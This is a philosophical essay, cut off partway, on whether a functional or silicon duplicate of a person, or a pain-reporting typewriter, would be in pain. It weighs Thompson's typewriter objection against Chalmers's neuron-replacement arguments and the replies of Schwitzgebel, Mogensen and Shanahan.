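# Would a brain replaced by a pain-reporting typewriter still judge itself to be in pain?

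## The argument from judgement and the question it answers

Functionalism is the view that a mental state such as pain depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. One argument for it is that if silicon chips that did the same work replaced a person's neurons, she would still judge herself to be in pain, so pain must be a matter of organisation. Jack Thompson replied in *Does illusionism kill sentientism?*, a 2026 essay in his Substack newsletter jacktlab, that a typewriter that replaced her brain and printed "I am in pain, and it's awful!" would also "judge" itself to be in pain. He argued that anyone who rules out the typewriter because it is organised differently assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

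### What the word "pain" picks out

A question about reference underlies the exchange. Most people learn the word "pain" by ostension, that is, by pointing at examples such as a burn, a cut, a pinch, or salt in a wound, rather than from a definition. "Pain" then means whatever feeling those have in common. But pointing can be ambiguous. Thompson compares this to a person who points at a golden chalice full of H₂O and says "that's water". She may mean the substance in the cup, any clear, runny liquid that does not burn, or whatever happens to be in that chalice. A listener can find out by asking her what makes the stuff water.

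Asked the same question about pain, a person can answer from introspection only that the state feels bad. But whenever she is in pain, her nervous system is in some physical state, which also puts her in a functional state, one that injury tends to cause and that makes her want it to stop. Both states can explain why she judges that something bad is happening to her. Thompson argues that the two have occurred together in every pain she has ever had, so she cannot tell from experience which of them she has been calling pain.

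Philosophers imagine cases in which the usual causes and effects of pain occur without its usual physical state, or the reverse. David Lewis invented a well-known pair in 1980, which *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) compares. In "mad pain", the physical state is the ordinary human one, but its causes and effects are nothing like those of ordinary pain. In "Martian pain", the causes and effects are ordinary, but the physical state is the inflation of cavities in the feet, where humans have activity in C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre used in this literature as a stand-in for whatever the neural basis of pain turns out to be). If "pain" names the causal role, only the Martian has it, whereas if it names the human physical state, only the madman can have it. A person with silicon chips for neurons is like the Martian in having the ordinary causes and effects of pain but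 a different physical state.

### Functional organisation

A functional organisation is a pattern of causes and effects that leaves out what the causes and effects consist of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies it in three parts:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
- rules of dependence, which fix how each component's next state follows from the previous states of all the components and from the inputs, and how the outputs follow from those previous states.

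A physical system realises the organisation when it divides into parts that obey the rules. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block gives a small example, a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It needs only one component, with two states, S1 and S2.

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Emit nothing; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
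| Dime | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

When the machine is in S1, a dime buys a Coke and the machine stays in S1. A nickel buys nothing yet but moves the machine to S2, where a second nickel buys a Coke and a dime buys a Coke with a nickel in change. S2 works as a record that someone has already paid five cents, although the word "record" doesn't appear in the table. The table's four cells fully specify S1 and S2 as functional states.

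An engineer could build this machine from gears, with a lever that sits to the left in S1 and to the right in S2, or from transistors, with a low voltage for S1 and a high one for S2. Block points out that the two states can be almost anything, even something nonphysical, as long as they connect with each other and with the coins and bottles as the table requires.

That proviso is stricter than it looks, because a machine table also fixes what would have happened on a different input. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, imagines someone who shouts "one" twice at a bucket of water. A theorist could afterwards pair each configuration of the water with a state in some machine table, and each trace of heat with an output. The bucket still would not realise the table, because the water follows no rule that settles what it would have done on other inputs. By the same standard, a box that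 released a Coke at the right moments all afternoon would not realise Block's table if it would also have released one for a single nickel.

Chalmers adds two conditions for two systems to count as functional duplicates. First, the description of their organisation must be detailed enough to determine everything each system is disposed to do. Describing the brain as two interacting hemispheres would be far too coarse, but describing it at the level of single neurons is probably enough. Second, the systems must be in corresponding states at the time. A person's sleeping twin might share her organisation in a loose sense, but he does not share her experiences.

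### From the drinks machine to pain

No functionalist thinks that a Coke machine wants a nickel. The proposal is that a vastly larger description of the same kind captures a mind. Block shows how a definition of pain would go, using a deliberately silly theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the sound "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing the two mental words with variables yields this:

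*x* is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both F₂ and "ouch", F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and *x* is in F₁.

For a full psychological theory T, with inputs I and outputs O, the form is

*x* is in pain ↔ ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ, I₁ … Iₖ, O₁ … Oₘ) and *x* has Fₚ],

where Fₚ is the variable that took the place of "pain". Read aloud, the formula means that there are some states or other which stand in all the relations that the theory describes, and that *x* is in the one that occupies pain's position. No mental word is left on the right-hand side.

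Block objects that anyone could build a device with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states that satisfy the toy definition, and it would feel nothing. Functionalists can agree that this device feels nothing, but they expect that for some sufficiently rich theory T, whatever satisfies the definition is in pain. Their critics doubt that adding more relations of the same sort could ever be enough for pain.

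Functionalists also differ over how closely pain is tied to functional organisation. Some identify pain with the functional property itself. Lewis took "pain" to work more like "the winning number", which picks out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. On his view, pain plays the same role in humans and Martians, but the state that fills that role in humans is a brain state. Chalmers holds that, under the laws of nature in the actual world, the same fine-grained organisation always comes with the same experience. He leaves open whether experience is anything over and above the physical process. All three positions are functionalist in the broad sense used here, since on each of them a creature's organisation determines whether it is in pain.

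### Belief, pain and the rival views

A person can be a functionalist about some mental states and not others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), philosophers have often found beliefs easier to define functionally than pains. A belief is, roughly, a state that perception or inference produces and that combines with desires to produce action, and this description doesn't obviously leave anything out. Many people think a functional description of pain leaves out the main thing, which is how the pain feels. Someone who accepts functionalism for belief but rejects it for pain will say that the silicon double sincerely believes it is in pain and may be mistaken.

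The biological view holds that pain requires living neural tissue, or some other specific material, as well as the right organisation. The closely related identity theory equates each type of mental state with a type of neural state. In *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) says the disagreement with functionalists is about what all pains have in common that makes them pains. A functionalist can accept that every human pain is a brain event, and denies only that being a brain event is what makes it a pain.

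Dualists hold that the mind, or at least felt character, is nonphysical. Their view can overlap with functionalism, because a nonphysical state could play the causal role of pain as well as a physical one could. A dualist may also accept Chalmers's proposed law that felt character goes with organisation, but she cannot accept that pain is nothing more than a physically realised role.

None of these views has majority support. Of the philosophers who answered the question about consciousness in Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, 33% favoured functionalism, 22% dualism and 13% the identity theory, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021).

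Thompson's title also uses the terms "illusionism" and "sentientism". Illusionism is the view that experiences seem to have a special, irreducibly subjective felt character but do not have it. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, stresses that illusionists accept that people feel pain and reject only a certain conception of what feeling pain involves. Sentientism is the view that a being matters morally because it can have good and bad experiences. Thompson doubts that the two views are compatible if "pain" gets its meaning by pointing. He still put his credence in illusionism at about 60% in a June 2026 update to *Why I am not (yet) an illusionist*.

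### The argument step by step

Let Anna be a person with a burnt hand, and let her double be a system with silicon chips where she has neurons.

1. Anna is in pain, and she judges that she is in pain.
2. The double is a functional duplicate of Anna.
3. Functional duplicates make the same judgements about whether they are in pain.
4. So the double judges that it is in pain (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. If the double makes the same judgement as Anna about being in pain, then it has the same pain. **This is the step from "same judgement" to "same pain".**
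6. So the double is in pain (from 4 and 5).
7. Nothing in the argument turns on who Anna is or on the choice of silicon, so it applies to any person and any material.
8. So pain depends on functional organisation and not on material.

Line 7 is a stronger claim than its wording suggests. A single silicon double would show only that pain doesn't require neurons. Chips and neurons might share some electrical property that pain requires and gears would lack. The argument establishes functionalism only if it holds for every change of material that preserves the organisation. In Thompson's version, the further conclusion is that the word "pain" must have referred to a functional state all along.

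"Pain" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. Frankish distinguishes a functional sense of the word, which covers the whole complex reaction to harm, from a sense in which it stands for an inner awfulness distinct from all reactions. The double is in pain in the functional sense by construction, so this needs no argument. The dispute is about whether the double hurts. Lewis, in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, refused to separate the two issues, writing that for a state to be pain and for it to feel painful "are likewise one ...". A functionalist who follows him cannot claim that the double has unfelt pain.

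Line 3 assumes functionalism about one sort of belief. Chalmers flags this assumption when he discusses a partly silicon person, who will misjudge his own faded experiences "on a functional construal of judgment". A critic who thinks that real judgement also needs a brain can reject line 3. A critic who holds the biological view only about pain will accept line 3 and reject line 5. Chalmers's own case addresses line 5 with a series of doubles, each with more chips and fewer neurons than the last.

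### Circular premises and disputed ones

An argument begs the question when only someone who already accepts its conclusion has reason to grant one of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates this with an argument that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings. Everyone may agree that murder is wrong, but the dispute is over whether execution is murder, and the arguer has assumed that it is. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the argument gives an undecided listener no new reason to believe it.

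Whether an argument begs the question depends on where the support for its premises comes from. It isn't enough that the other side rejects a premise, because anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one, and every valid argument would then beg the question against its opponents. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, compares two ways to define the wrong kind of support. On the objective account, an argument is circular if nobody could justifiably believe a premise without first having grounds for the conclusion. On the subjective account, it is circular if the arguer's belief in the premise in fact rests on her belief in the conclusion, or on her reasons for it.

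Ritola's example is the inference from "Jones is a man who has never married" to "Jones is a bachelor". The argument is circular if the speaker once took Jones for a bachelor on a hunch, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot the hunch. It is not circular if the speaker has seen the municipal register, even though the words are the same. Ritola concludes that theorists need both accounts.

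Line 5 of the argument from judgement may pass or fail this test, depending on how it is defended. If a functionalist defends it by saying that the double shares Anna's organisation and that pain consists in that organisation, the defence assumes the argument's conclusion. Sydney Shoemaker's account of introspection comes close to this. He defines pain partly by its tendency to cause the belief that one is in pain, and that belief partly by its being a direct effect of pain, so line 5 follows almost automatically. But a critic who doubts functionalism about pain has no reason to accept these definitions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports George Bealer's objection that they are themselves circular.

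The functionalist might instead appeal to how reliably attentive, rational people judge their own experiences, which is evidence that someone with no view about functionalism can weigh. The critic can answer that all this evidence comes from creatures with brains and so gives little support to claims about silicon. That may be a good answer, but it shows only that the evidence for line 5 is contested, not that the argument is circular. Thompson makes a narrower charge, that only someone who already believes that organisation matters more than biology has a reason to admit the chips and exclude the typewriter. Whether he is right depends on what the functionalist denies the typewriter. If the functionalist says that it makes no judgement, this relies on a view about judgement that a critic of functionalism about pain might share. If the functionalist says that it judges but feels no pain because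 its organisation is wrong, this assumes the view of pain that the argument was meant to establish.

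## A brain rebuilt neuron by neuron from silicon chips

Some people find it obvious that a silicon brain could feel pain, and others find it absurd. Chalmers puts little weight on either reaction, since a hundred billion neurons would seem just as unlikely a source of headaches to anyone who didn't already know that they produce them. His argument from gradual replacement is meant to get past this disagreement. It supports line 5 of the argument from judgement, the step from "same judgement" to "same pain". Chalmers starts by assuming that functionalism about pain is false and works out what would follow.

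### From a person to Robot

Suppose pain requires neurons. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms while the crowd shouts. Robot, his functional duplicate with silicon chips in place of neurons, is in the same situation. It responds to the same sights and sounds and complains about its head in the same words, but by assumption it feels nothing.

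A long series of small operations connects the two. In the first, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip. Detectors on the chip register the electrical and chemical signals the neuron used to receive, the chip computes how the neuron would have responded, and effectors pass the result to the neighbouring cells. Those cells receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before. When surgeons replace the neuron next door, the two chips can exchange digital signals without any chemistry between them. As the silicon region grows, it needs biochemistry only along its edge, where it meets the remaining cells, and the last operation removes that edge. If other brain cells, such as glia, turn out to contribute to the brain's processing, chips replace them as well.

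Every stage keeps the original brain's functional organisation at the level of single neurons, so everyone in the series is disposed to say and do the same things.

Chalmers allows that experience might dwindle as chips replace neurons, but he argues that the middle of the series would then contain people of a very implausible kind. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) instead presents the argument as an induction, in which one chip makes a negligible difference to a person's consciousness, so a second chip does too, and so on until the whole brain is silicon and still conscious. Chalmers does not make that argument, and the same reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, because taking a single grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap.

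### Could the headache stop all at once?

If the person at one end of the series has a headache and Robot at the other end feels nothing, the headache must either stop suddenly at some point in between or fade.

Chalmers dismisses the idea that experience would stop suddenly. If it did, replacing one neuron with a chip could eliminate a whole field of experience, and surgeons could switch the field on and off by swapping the two back and forth. They could even divide the operation into smaller steps, until replacing a few molecules made the difference. Any particular cut-off would be arbitrary. It would also require a kind of jump found nowhere else in nature, since in every known fundamental law one quantity depends continuously on another.

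The blinking may be less strange than it sounds. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points to evidence that ordinary experience comes in separate frames, with gaps that nobody notices because nobody is conscious during them. The complaint about jumps in nature is harder to answer. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, respond that gradual causes can have abrupt effects if what matters about a system is the stable state it settles into. Their example is the equation

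dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where H is the vividness of an experience and L goes down as the number of active neurons does. For values of L between −¼ and 0, H can settle either at zero or at a vivid level given by H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. As L falls from 0 towards −¼, the vivid level drops only from 1 to about 0.71. Just below −¼ that level no longer exists, and H runs down to zero.

Chalmers anticipated this kind of reply, noting that even in such systems the affected quantity passes through intermediate values, so somebody would still have faded experiences. But in this model the values between 0.71 and zero occur only while H is running down, and no stage of the replacement leaves a patient stuck at one of them. Mogensen objects that the equation alone doesn't settle whether the fall is fast or slow. He also finds no reason in the paper to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one.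 Sebastián and Martínez have shown that a collapse is compatible with continuous laws, which weakens Chalmers's case against sudden loss, but they haven't shown that such a collapse is likely.

### Joe's mild twinge

The other possibility is that the headache fades. Chalmers gives the name Joe to a person somewhere around the middle of the series. Joe feels the mildest twinge where the original has a throbbing headache. He sees faded pink instead of bright red, and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But he still says that his head is throbbing, and may well complain about the noise, because his functional organisation is the same as the original's.

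Joe's words alone would not show much, since people can say things they don't believe. But on the functional view of judgement assumed in line 3 of the argument, Joe also judges that he has a throbbing headache, because his organisation hasn't changed. So he is sincere but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, and no amount of attention or reflection could correct his mistake.

Chalmers finds this very hard to believe of someone who is conscious and thinks as clearly as anyone else. The linking principle behind his reaction connects judgement with experience:

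*A rational, conscious being whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired is generally right about what it is experiencing.*

Chalmers bases this on familiar cases. When someone drifts off to sleep, her experience and abilities fade together, and she doesn't judge that she is wide awake. A dog experiences colour less richly than a person does and is also worse at telling colours apart. On the hypothesis, Joe's experience has faded but his abilities have not, so he can still sort the many shades of red that look much the same to him. Chalmers sets aside patients who deny that they are blind, arguing that their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

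The principle covers only conscious beings, so Robot's false claims wouldn't violate it. Chalmers concedes that a system with no experience might well make such claims, because "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". The argument therefore needs the intermediate stages, where Joe does have experiences to be wrong about. If Robot feels nothing and a sudden loss of experience is ruled out, then someone like Joe is possible, and the principle counts against that.

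Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument that falls short of proof. Joe's predicament involves no contradiction, and an opponent can accept that people like him are possible. Chalmers compares the case to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for, though it doesn't show which one is correct.

### The patient who cannot cry out

John Searle imagined the same operation from the patient's point of view and described a worse outcome than Joe's. As chips replace more of the brain, the patient's field of experience shrinks. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to shout that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, beyond his control, "I see a red object in front of me." His beliefs about his experience are true, but they have no effect on what he says or does.

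Chalmers replies that nothing in this patient's brain could support the new beliefs. Going from enjoying a basketball game to silent horror is a large change of mind, and it ought to involve a change in some process, even if behaviour stays the same. But the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported the ordinary beliefs, and Searle would hardly say that the chips support the horror. Only a very strong form of dualism, on which beliefs can change while all the processing stays the same, would allow such a change.

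This seems right, but it shows only that Joe acquires no *new* beliefs, provided that a change of belief requires a change in processing. It doesn't show that he keeps his old ones. Someone who thinks that judgement, like pain, requires neurons can say that Joe's judgements disappear along with his headache, and that less and less of what he says expresses a judgement. On that view, Joe isn't wrong about his pain, because once the pain has gone he no longer makes any judgement about it.

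Chalmers's own position raises a related difficulty. The blog essay Vacchablogga's *fading qualia* notes that Chalmers elsewhere allows a judgement about a present experience to consist partly of that experience. If so, functional organisation fixes the judgement only if it also fixes the experience, and assuming that it fixes the experience would beg the question. The essay suggests a weaker premise, that organisation fixes a person's judgements about whether her experience has *changed*. On this premise, Joe mistakenly judges that his headache is as bad as before the surgery, and the argument can proceed.

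### A switch between neurons and chips

Even if Joe's case rules out a Robot with no experiences, it doesn't show that Robot's experiences are the same as the original's. Robot might see blue where the original sees red, and a person halfway between them needn't be badly wrong about anything, because the contrasts and intensities he reports could all be there. Chalmers addresses this possibility with a second argument, which he calls "dancing qualia". If Robot's experiences do differ from the original's, somewhere in the series there must be two stages that differ noticeably in experience but in at most a tenth of the brain. Surgeons build the silicon version of that tenth, install it in the person's head as a backup, and add a switch. When he flips the switch, his experience of the apple in front of him changes from red to blue, and flipping it back restores the red. He notices nothing,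 however closely he attends, because his organisation develops just as it would have without the switch being flipped. The same switch could change a headache from throbbing to faint and back. Sebastián points out in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that when people miss large changes in a scene, they could catch them by attending to the right feature, whereas attention would not help here.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that this reasoning confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, the person must compare it with a remembered red. They argue that remembering a colour reuses some of the machinery for seeing it, so with the silicon visual cortex connected, he both sees and remembers a blue apple and has no contrast to notice. They add that Chalmers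 merely assumes that one person has both experiences, when the switch might instead connect the body to two subjects in turn. Chalmers limited the replaced portion to a tenth partly to avoid that suggestion. If there is only one person, the memory account still leaves him in error, because he is now wrong about what he saw a second ago, but that is easier to believe than a mistake about what he is seeing now. Chalmers originally thought the switching argument was more powerful than the one about Joe, though according to Mogensen he has since come to prefer the latter.

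### Why trust Joe and not Robot?

The most direct objection to the linking principle is what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2022), calls an "audience problem". The argument is meant to persuade people who suspect that silicon can't support experience. These people don't believe Robot when it insists that its head is throbbing. If they did, they wouldn't need the argument. Yet the linking principle requires them to trust Joe, who says the same thing and whose brain is already half silicon.

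Schwitzgebel thinks that she has no stable way to do this. If she holds that genuine introspection can't go wrong, then Robot produces the same words by some process other than introspection, and she has no assurance that Joe is introspecting either. If she holds that introspection is fallible, then Robot may be introspecting and getting it wrong, and so may Joe.

He also describes how the mistake could happen. In his example, a person introspects using a brain module that queries other regions and forms judgements from their replies. Surgeons have replaced the region responsible for thirst with chips. When the module queries that region, it gets exactly the reply that neurons would have sent, because the chips reproduce the neurons' outputs. So the patient concludes that he is thirsty, whether or not he feels thirsty. Schwitzgebel admits that this oversimplifies introspection, but a more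 realistic account would have the same consequence, since the thought experiment stipulates that the signals are the same. His later post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), compares the patient to someone looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green. Even if her eyesight were excellent, it would be unsurprising if she thought the tree was green.

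Chalmers can point out that Joe is conscious and Robot isn't. The linking principle therefore applies only to Joe, so it is consistent to trust his judgements and distrust Robot's. But this doesn't explain why being conscious should make Joe's judgements accurate. The chips in his pain system send the same signals as Robot's, and his remaining neurons can't detect that a signal came from silicon. The 2024 post describes the difficulty using two neighbouring stages. A sceptic can extend her trust in ordinary people forwards along the series, or her distrust of Robot backwards, and the set-up gives her no reason to prefer either direction.

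Evidence about human beings doesn't settle the direction either, because, as Vacchablogga points out, it fits equally well with a narrower principle that covers only rational beings who have always been made of the same sort of material as humans. Carrying out the operation wouldn't help us choose between the principles, since Chalmers himself says he knows in advance what the patient would report. The broader principle is simpler, which is some reason to prefer it. But if the argument relies on simplicity, a functionalist could appeal to simplicity directly and leave out the operation.

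Rejecting the broader principle means accepting that what a person is made of could make her systematically wrong about her experiences even when she reasons perfectly well. It is then hard for any of us to say how we know we aren't in that position. Evolution doesn't explain how we know, because a creature that is right about its pains leaves no more offspring than a functional duplicate that is wrong about them. Vacchablogga concludes that people who theorise about consciousness have a practical reason to assume the principle, since they can't get started without relying on their own experiences. Someone deciding whether to have a computer replace her brain shouldn't rely on that assumption, because she needs evidence that the principle is true, and researchers' need to assume it isn't evidence.

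Schwitzgebel objects to the argument but not to its conclusion. He thinks sophisticated aliens made of very different materials would probably be conscious, because otherwise humans would be suspiciously lucky in what they are made of.

### Whether Joe has any experience at all

Without disputing the linking principle, Andreas Mogensen denies that anyone in the series violates it. On one version of the biological view, a headache simply *is* a certain pattern of brain activity, spread across much of the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes doubtful whether it still counts as a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it bit by bit with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

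Likewise, on this view, Joe doesn't have a mild twinge, because a twinge would be a different pattern of brain activity and nothing in his head has that pattern. It is indeterminate whether he has the original's throbbing headache or any of the original's other experiences. Since he certainly has no other experience, it is indeterminate whether he has any experience at all. So nobody in the series can truthfully be described as conscious and badly wrong about what they are experiencing. Joe may claim to be definitely conscious when this is indeterminate, but the familiar cases behind the linking principle include no uncontroversial example of someone in his condition.

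This reply rests on two assumptions. One is vagueness, the claim that there can be borderline cases of consciousness. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find this hard to accept, because it seems that a creature must either feel something or feel nothing. Mogensen answers that conscious animals evolved in small steps from creatures that were not conscious, and that a sharp line between them is hard to believe. He adds that insisting on a sharp line comes close to begging the question. "Brain activity" is a vague term, so anyone who takes consciousness to be a kind of brain activity already has a reason to expect borderline cases.

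Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can know. On their theory, some particular neuron is the last one that matters, and the headache vanishes suddenly. On another common theory of vagueness, it is true that there is a last stage with the headache, but it is not true of any particular stage that it is the last. To make sudden loss less alarming, Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but every legible line still describes the socks as bright yellow, until there is no line left. In the same way, an experience might deteriorate as a physical vehicle but continue to present the world just as vividly until it is gone.

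The comparison suits colour better than pain. When someone looks at a yellow jersey, the brightness seems to belong to the jersey, just as the brightness of the socks belongs to the socks. It is less clear that the badness of a headache belongs to something the headache represents. If it belongs to the headache itself, a fainter vehicle might hurt less, and Joe might feel only a mild twinge after all.

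The other assumption is holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience at a given time are conscious only because they belong to one overall experience. Mogensen needs it because surgeons could first replace all the neurons that encode pain, and no others. Without holism, Joe might then keep his sights and sounds and lose only the headache. He would be conscious, without a headache, and sincerely convinced that he had one, which is exactly the situation that Chalmers finds incredible. Under holism, if the brain-wide pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the whole experience, headache included. If it doesn't, he loses the sights and sounds as well.

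Holism is controversial, and Mogensen says that people can reject it without begging the question. But Chalmers accepts it, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to it. A leading reason to reject holism comes from theories that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such activity may never reach the systems a person uses to report and judge, so those theories also give some reason to doubt the linking principle. Mogensen allows that an opponent might find other grounds for rejecting holism that don't cast doubt on that principle.

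### When the critic is the patient

Murray Shanahan imagines performing the operation on a critic of functionalism, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Tononi originated integrated information theory, which uses a quantity called Φ to measure how conscious a system is. Roughly, Φ is high when the parts of a system strongly influence one another as a whole. Conventional digital computers have very little Φ, so Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch hold that a computer simulation of a human brain, even one accurate down to the last synapse, would experience nothing.

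Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines tiny robots that replace Tononi's neurons one at a time without his knowledge. The robots relay signals to and from an external computer, which also takes over the connections between neurons it has already simulated. The computer's takeover of these connections matters because chips wired together like neurons might preserve the feedback that gives a brain its high Φ. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious, and is then shown a scan of his own head.

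Twin Tononi can refuse to believe the scan, but the scan is accurate. He can conclude that he isn't conscious. That seems unlikely, because Tononi and Koch call their own consciousness the one fact they are absolutely certain of, and whatever leads Tononi to say so has a counterpart in his twin. Or he can give up his opposition to functionalism, as Shanahan expects. The original Tononi would then have to tell his twin that the twin is mistaken about being conscious.

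Shanahan then imagines that someone tortures Twin Tononi and afterwards restores his biological neurons, with all the memories in place. According to the theory nobody suffered, yet the restored Tononi will complain bitterly. Shanahan next offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memories erased before the neurons are restored. A firm believer in the theory should accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would. He is probably right, but a refusal wouldn't show much, because someone who was 90% sure of the theory would still face a one-in-ten chance of torture for $10,000.

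Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is stronger. Tononi didn't find out that he was conscious by measuring his Φ, and its level plays no part in producing his claim to be conscious. His twin makes the same claim through a matching chain of causes, so it is hard to see why Tononi's certainty should count as knowledge and his twin's as a mistake. A critic could borrow Schwitzgebel's comparison with sight and reply that a person looking at a real green tree knows that it is green, even though a rigged red tree would look the same to her. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary self-knowledge, but a critic who uses it must give up the idea that everyone is infallible about whether she is conscious, and with it the absolute certainty from which Tononi and Koch start.

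### What follows if the premises hold

If the linking principle covers partly silicon people and the rest of Chalmers's reasoning is sound, then under the actual laws of nature a silicon duplicate of a conscious person is also conscious. If the switching argument is sound too, the duplicate has the same experiences as the person, apart perhaps from differences too slight to notice, so the duplicate of someone with a burnt hand feels the pain of a burnt hand. A similar series of replacements could lead to a brain made of water pipes, or of people passing messages, as long as every step preserves the organisation. The argument does not apply to a typewriter, because its organisation is nothing like a brain's.

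Even if the neuron-replacement argument succeeded completely, it would not establish the further conclusion in Jack Thompson's version, that the word "pain" has referred to a functional state all along. A law linking pain with a certain organisation doesn't show that pain *is* a functional state. Assuming from the start that the concept of pain is functional would support that conclusion, but Chalmers points out that this would make the argument circular.

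Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, reports that Rosa Cao, Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith doubt that a strict silicon duplicate is possible, because neurons rely on processes such as the diffusion of nitric oxide that probably can't be reproduced without the same chemistry. Chalmers replies that his principle concerns only systems that share the brain's organisation, so it would still be true if silicon systems could never share it. It would then imply nothing about any silicon system that someone might build. Others object even to a perfect duplicate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a possible view on which consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon. Someone with this view still has to say what happens to Joe, and can follow either Schwitzgebel or Mogensen.

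Someone who thinks pain is biological can therefore reject the argument in several ways. She can say that judgement is biological too, that Joe's introspection is unreliable, or that it is indeterminate whether he feels anything. She has few ways to reject it if she is a functionalist about belief, thinks every creature is either definitely conscious or definitely not, and is sure that nobody who is conscious and thinking clearly could mistake a twinge for a throbbing headache.

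## A typewriter that prints "I am in pain"

Every operation in Chalmers's series preserves the brain's organisation, so the series never leads to a typewriter. In Thompson's jacktlab essay, the typewriter replaces the whole brain in one step. Thompson asks why reasoning that works for the chips shouldn't also work for the typewriter. He isn't suggesting that the machine would be in pain. The two arguments appear side by side below, applied to Anna and her burnt hand.

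| | Chips | Typewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Anna is in pain and judges that she is | The same |
| Replacement | Chips that do the same work replace her neurons | A typewriter that prints the sentence replaces her brain |
| What survives | She still judges that she is in pain | "She" still "judges" that she is in pain |
| Principle | "Pain" refers to whatever keeps the judgement going | The same |
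| What kept it going | Her functional organisation | The mechanism that prints the sentence |
| Conclusion | "Pain" refers to a functional state | "Pain" refers to whatever prints the sentence |

Nobody accepts the conclusion in the right column. Since both columns rely on the same principle, a functionalist who wants to keep the conclusion in the left column has to find a difference earlier in the two columns.

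If the argument has a flaw, it is most likely in the claim that the judgement survives. Thompson puts quotation marks around "I" and "judge" when he describes the typewriter, but not when he describes the chips. This seems to concede that the typewriter doesn't really judge, in which case the argument in the right column fails before the question of pain arises. Thompson could answer that the quotation marks belong in both columns, because nobody has shown that the chips judge in any fuller sense. The functionalist would then need an account of judgement that includes the chips and excludes the typewriter, and she couldn't base it on claims about pain.

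### Three meanings of "judge"

Judging that one is in pain might just mean producing the sentence "I am in pain." It might mean having a state with the causes and effects of a belief, which injury tends to cause and which, together with desires, leads to action. Or it might mean having a conscious thought, one that feels like something to the person who has it.

| To judge that one is in pain is to… | Do the chips judge? | Does the typewriter? |
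|---|---|---|
| produce the sentence | Yes | Yes |
| have a state with the causal role of the belief | Yes | No |
| have a conscious thought | Disputed | No reason to think so |

The parallel holds only if judging is just producing the sentence. If judging is instead having a conscious thought, a critic can reject line 3, the claim that functional duplicates make the same judgements, without appealing to the typewriter example.

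Hardly anyone thinks that producing the sentence "I am in pain" is enough for being in pain. Behaviourists come closest, since they identify mental states with dispositions to behave, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) remark in *AI Wellbeing* that behaviourism is not popular now. Even a behaviourist would ask how the typewriter behaves in other circumstances, and it prints the same sentence in all of them. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) considers a hypnotised man whose only symptom is a disposition to say that his wrist hurts. Dennett expects everyone to agree about such an extreme case, presumably that the man isn't in pain.

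### A burn, an aspirin and some questions

The difference between the chips and the typewriter is easiest to see in individual trials. Suppose an experimenter tests Anna, her silicon double and the typewriter on a day when Anna's hand has healed.

The experimenter touches each of them with a hot pan. Anna and the double say nothing about pain beforehand, then snatch their hands away and complain. The typewriter prints its sentence before, during and after the touch, so its output carries no information about injury.

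Aspirin works at least partly at the injury, where, as Dennett explains, it counteracts bradykinin, a substance that keeps stimulating the pain nerves after the initial damage. The double has chips only in its head, so aspirin still quiets the nerves in its hand, and the double reports some relief. Morphine acts inside the brain, so it would help the double only if the chips also reproduced the neurons' response to morphine. No drug would change what the typewriter prints.

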